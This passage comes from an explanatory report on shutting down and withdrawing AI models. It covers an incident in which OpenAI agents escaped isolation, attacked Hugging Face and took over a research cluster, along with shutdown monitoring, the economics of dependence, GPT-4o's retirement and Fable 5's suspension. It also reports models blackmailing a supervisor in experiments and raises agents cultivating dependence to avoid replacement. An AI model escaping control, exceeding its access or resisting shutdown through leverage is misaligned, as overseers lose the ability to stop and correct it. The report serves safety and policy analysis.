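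On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, staff would need a reason to let it continue, though it is unclear whether that day's alert would have been severe enough for the rule to apply. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But this is a test in hindsight, and OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its investigation.

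OpenAI eventually wants a fully autonomous shutdown procedure for severe problems. This would remove the delay while people decide, but it would have to run somewhere the agents could not reach. That would be difficult, since the agents in this incident became administrators of a research cluster. OpenAI is also training agents to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, to reduce the need for shutdowns.

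On 20 August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, published advice for organisations that build or use agents. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the advice tells them to maintain an emergency shutdown capability so that they can rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. The NCSC also recommends planning for possible failures, restricting and monitoring what agents can do, and making each action traceable to a particular system or user. Hugging Face spent several days not knowing whose agents had attacked it, which traceability could have prevented. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice followed several incidents of unsanctioned AI activity, and formal guidance will eventually replace it.

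The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. These logs and investigations would gradually build a record that product withdrawals can't provide, including cases where an agent got past a control and nobody outside the company noticed.

There is still little public evidence about which developer is best prepared. Nobody appears to have published grades that specifically compare the leading developers' plans for containing and stopping their own agents. No developer appears to have reported a full shutdown drill, in which staff have to find and stop a capable agent that is trying to keep running. California's proposed tests of shutdown procedures might require something similar, but they are not yet law.

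OpenAI says it is investing in automated tests of its isolation barriers against simulated attacks. Those tests can show whether an agent is likely to escape, but a drill would also measure how long people take to respond when one does. In the July incident, more than seven weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the alert that led to the shutdown, and another ten days passed before OpenAI found the last known checkpoint.

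## When people and businesses depend on the system

OpenAI could lock away the prototype behind the July attack without disrupting customers, because none were using it. A developer that wants to stop a widely used model has to weigh the danger against the losses to the users, firms and public services that rely on it. This dependence is called economic entanglement. Even a shutdown switch that works perfectly can achieve little if the people authorized to use it wait for more evidence, stop only part of the service, or turn it back on under pressure.

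### How dependence delays a decision

Suppose that stopping a model for a few weeks would cost $0.5 billion, and that leaving it running would cause $10 billion of harm if a suspected danger is real. Stopping is worthwhile once the chance that the danger is real exceeds 0.5/10, or 5%. If ten times as much business depends on the model, stopping it costs $5 billion and the threshold rises to 50%. Evidence that would have justified a shutdown at the lower threshold now justifies only an investigation, and the model keeps running in the meantime.

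The threshold also rises if the decision-maker would bear the cost of stopping but only part of the harm. A developer that would lose $0.5 billion in sales by stopping, but would pay for only a tenth of the $10 billion in damage, has no commercial reason to act until the danger is 50% likely.

Waiting can be reasonable. If a hospital relies on a model, shutting it down may hurt patients, and that harm should count in the decision. But the developer may not know who would be harmed. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that other firms build products on top of the leading models, so people can depend on a model without dealing with its developer. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks who gets to shut off AI embedded in a company's software, the supplier or the company's own head of technology. Each may expect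 the other to do it.

Few past withdrawals raised these problems. Hardly anybody depended on Tay or the Galactica demo, and when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, it had the previous version ready, so users kept a working service. But an earlier version is much less useful if it has the same fault. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped a whole family of related models, and a developer whose products all belonged to such a family would have no safe model to go back to.

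### The retirement and return of GPT-4o

User protests have already reversed the withdrawal of one AI model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others, according to New York Times reporting cited by VentureBeat, treated it as a romantic partner or their main source of comfort. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it promised substantial notice before any future removal.

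OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move uses such as generating creative ideas to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. In the same announcement, on 29 January 2026, the company set a second retirement date of 13 February. It said that newer models had better personalities and more settings to adjust them, and that most people had moved to GPT-5.2. By its count, just one user in a thousand (0.1%) still picked GPT-4o on a given day.

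That is still 100,000 people out of every 100 million. The figure may also understate the model's popularity among people who could use it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers and does not say whether the 0.1% is a share of all users. A few days before the second retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to replace the model themselves. They could only imitate it, because OpenAI has never published its weights.

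This time OpenAI went ahead, but other companies' software could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's application programming interface (API). One chat version was due to leave the API on 16 February 2026, and OpenAI has scheduled other versions to shut down on 14 January 2027.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its withdrawal from ChatGPT by about six months, even though nobody had engineered that attachment to protect the model. OpenAI had trained it to please people, presumably to make a better product rather than one that was hard to retire.

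This case is a limited precedent for an emergency. OpenAI was simplifying its range of models, not stopping a danger, so it lost little by giving way. It might well have refused if it had believed that GPT-4o was seriously hurting people. But product and safety decisions can overlap. OpenAI had listed emotional over-reliance among its safety concerns after the April 2025 update, and the users who relied on GPT-4o most heavily were probably also the most determined to keep it. A developer that has to withdraw a model because people are too attached to it should therefore expect the strongest opposition from the people it is trying to protect.

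### The effects of suspending Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 caused most customers little immediate trouble. According to the Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026), new sessions opened on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, while sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in errors. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (IO+, 2026) predicted a limited economic impact in Europe, where probably no company had yet built its whole business around the new models.

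Security teams had more reason to complain. Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. These organisations included healthcare, power and water providers, according to Rose, Rinke and Payne in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*. On 15 June a group of security leaders published an open letter calling on the government to reverse its order. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports more than 80 signatories.

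Allied governments learned that they could lose access overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but that the EU lost it days later. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals in his country had been piloting the model a foreign government had just switched off. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* also quotes Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, who thought that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be at fault if it failed to "build out and diversify".

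Pressure to restore access built quickly. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that the heads of technology companies including Nvidia and Adobe were talking to the administration to try to get the models back. Diplomats told Rose and colleagues that, at the opening dinner of the G7 summit on 15 June, representatives of several countries talked to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a plan to give "trusted partners" access. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026).

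Anthropic also improved its safeguards in those weeks, so it is hard to tell how much the pressure mattered. But the first organisations to regain access got the less restricted model, so the government apparently considered who needed the model and which users could be trusted, as well as how dangerous the model was. A government might also exempt the most important users of a system that was dangerous whoever used it, which would leave that system running in the most important organisations.

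#### What a suspension might cost the developer

The direct cost to a developer is easier to illustrate. Take a company with revenue running at $47 billion a year, and assume that one model earns 20% of it. The 20% is an assumption, not a reported figure. Taking the model offline for 18 days would forgo

$47 billion × 0.20 × 18/365 ≈ $0.46 billion.

That is about 1% of a year's revenue, which would hurt the company but not ruin it. The calculation also assumes that customers spend nothing on the company's other models in the meantime. Anthropic's loss on Fable 5 was probably smaller, since its other models stayed available and many subscribers had been due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June.

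On the same assumption, the model would bring in nearly $26 million a day. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. On those two figures alone, the company would do better to keep the model running and pay the fine, though it would also have to consider the expense of running the model, lawsuits and its relations with the government. A fixed maximum fine becomes a weaker deterrent as models earn more.

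### Planned retirements

Developers also retire models routinely, and they try to end customers' dependence on a model before withdrawing it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from its API and at least three months for specialised versions, but previews may get only two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Both companies recommend a replacement and advise customers to test it before they switch. The table compares two routine retirements with the final removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT and the suspension of Fable 5.

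| Withdrawal | Notice to users | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in OpenAI's API, due 11 December 2026 | Six months | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Claude Opus 4.5, due 22 January 2027 | 60 days | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | 15 days | Newer models, mainly GPT-5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5, 12 June 2026 | None | Default model or Claude Opus 4.8 |

The policies have exceptions. OpenAI may move faster when safety or compliance concerns require it. It is also giving customers only three months to stop using the remaining versions of GPT-4o in its API. That is half the stated minimum for generally available models, perhaps because OpenAI classes these versions differently. Anthropic's dates do not apply to the versions of its models that Amazon and Google operate themselves, because those companies set their own schedules.

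Including these retirements in the list of successful withdrawals would add little information, though it would make the list much longer, because most customers have had months to stop depending on a model by the time the developer retires it. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for ongoing studies and that users lose models they value. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again one day.

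Preparing for planned retirements could still make an emergency shutdown easier. In ITPro, Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, advises businesses to list where they use AI models and which suppliers their critical processes rely on. They can then arrange a fallback for the most important processes. A business that has already tested a second model for a retirement has done much of this work. Guccione worries most about smaller companies, which are likely to depend on the same few leading models and have less money to spend on alternatives. If enough customers had fallbacks, stopping a model would cause less disruption, and developers and governments would need less evidence of danger before acting.

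### Losing control without a hostile act

Replacing one model with another reduces dependence on the first model but not on AI in general. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how dependence on AI could erode human control even if no AI system seeks power, deceives anyone or resists being stopped.

They start by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests at all, however imperfectly. One reason is that people influence these institutions directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another is that the institutions need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of that work, the institutions would have less need to keep people satisfied.

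Competition would push them in this direction. A company that kept people in charge of decisions AI could make faster and more cheaply would lose business to one that didn't, so even managers who disliked the trend might follow it. The effects could also reinforce one another across institutions. For example, companies that grew rich through automation could buy political influence and use it to weaken rules that would slow them down. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible, which they regard as an existential catastrophe.

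On this account, a government could keep the legal power and the technical means to stop the AI systems that ran its tax offices, hospitals and power grid, but stopping them would bring those services down. Each small step towards this dependence might have been sensible, because it would have improved a service without removing the government's ability to stop the system.

Critics question whether people would lose influence if AI systems reliably did as they were asked. Citizens and officials could use such systems to notice that they were losing influence and work out how to prevent it. If the systems couldn't be trusted to help, the critics say, the underlying problem would be the familiar one of AI that doesn't follow human intentions. People can also keep power without doing useful work, as shareholders and pensioners do.

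Defenders of the argument can reply that competitors may see a problem and still fail to agree on a solution, and that pensioners rely on states that still need workers and taxpayers. Current evidence doesn't settle the matter. Societies came to depend on electricity without losing control of it, but electricity doesn't replace the people who make decisions. The argument describes a mechanism that could operate over many years, but it includes no estimate of how likely that mechanism is to prevail over people's efforts to stop it.

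### Reasons to doubt that dependence prevents shutdown

The suspension of Fable 5 went ahead despite the model's value, which is evidence against a strong version of the worry. Complaints from customers and allies may have shortened the suspension but did not prevent it.

It was an easy test, though, because few people had come to depend on the model in three days. A better test would be the sudden withdrawal of a model that thousands of companies had used for a year. If the government had ordered Anthropic to withdraw Opus 4.8 as well, customers would have lost the model that many of them fell back on.

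Customers can also switch suppliers, and the Fable 5 suspension encouraged them to prepare for it. According to Tom's Hardware, Alex Stamos, a security executive who signed the open letter, told The Verge that companies were rushing to arrange backup contracts with non-US suppliers of models with freely available weights. Ojha argues in *The AI Kill Switch* that allies now see American AI as something they hold on a "revocable license" and will build or buy alternatives.

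Stopping one company's model is less disruptive when customers can switch to another, but switching helps less if competing models share a fault, because customers would move from one dangerous model to another. Customers can also switch to models that run on their own machines, which could be beyond the reach of a shutdown order. Using a kill switch often or unpredictably could therefore push customers toward such models and reduce the number of systems it can stop.

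### Dependence that a system might cultivate

In all of these cases, people came to depend on a model because they found it useful or pleasant. A capable adversarial system might encourage dependence deliberately, for example by making itself hard to replace or by persuading users to object to its removal. Sourbut's list of what makes a system hard to unplug includes both kinds of dependence, but the evidence for them is very different, since these cases show only dependence that the system did not seek.

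GPT-4o falls between them. VentureBeat describes an argument that the model appeared to be "defending itself" through its users. Developers had trained it on human feedback to give answers that people found gratifying, people grew loyal to it, and their loyalty helped keep it in service. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon went further and treated the campaign to save GPT-4o as a sign that the model was unsafe. He called it "insufficiently aligned" and said he hoped it would die soon, though he later apologised for that phrase.

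This is an opinion about what caused the protest, and Roon's posts included no experiment to support it. The protest is evidence that a model's behaviour can affect how long it stays in service, but there is no sign that GPT-4o behaved differently when it had information about its retirement. People may also campaign for a product simply because it is good, as they do for discontinued cars and television programmes.

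Training could still produce dependence that looks deliberate, even if no system aims at it. Developers reward answers that users like, keep popular models in service for longer and copy their attractive qualities into later ones. According to OpenAI, feedback from GPT-4o's supporters "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including improvements to their personality. Over many generations, this could favour models that people are increasingly reluctant to lose. Developers can also select against this tendency, as OpenAI did when it rolled back the flattering update in April 2025.

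The evidence of models trying to influence a shutdown decision comes from experiments such as Anthropic's, in which models threatened to expose a supervisor's affair. Blackmail is crude and immediate, and a model that resorts to it may not be able or inclined to spend months making a company rely on the model itself. No published experiment appears to have measured whether models can or would do this.

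Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give a coding agent a long project and, in half of the runs, tell it that the company planned to move to a competitor's model the following month. They could then check whether those runs produced software that was harder to transfer, less complete instructions, or advice that favoured staying with the current supplier. Without such a comparison, a company whose software works with only one model can't tell whether the model deliberately made it that way or the company's programmers did so because they were rushed.
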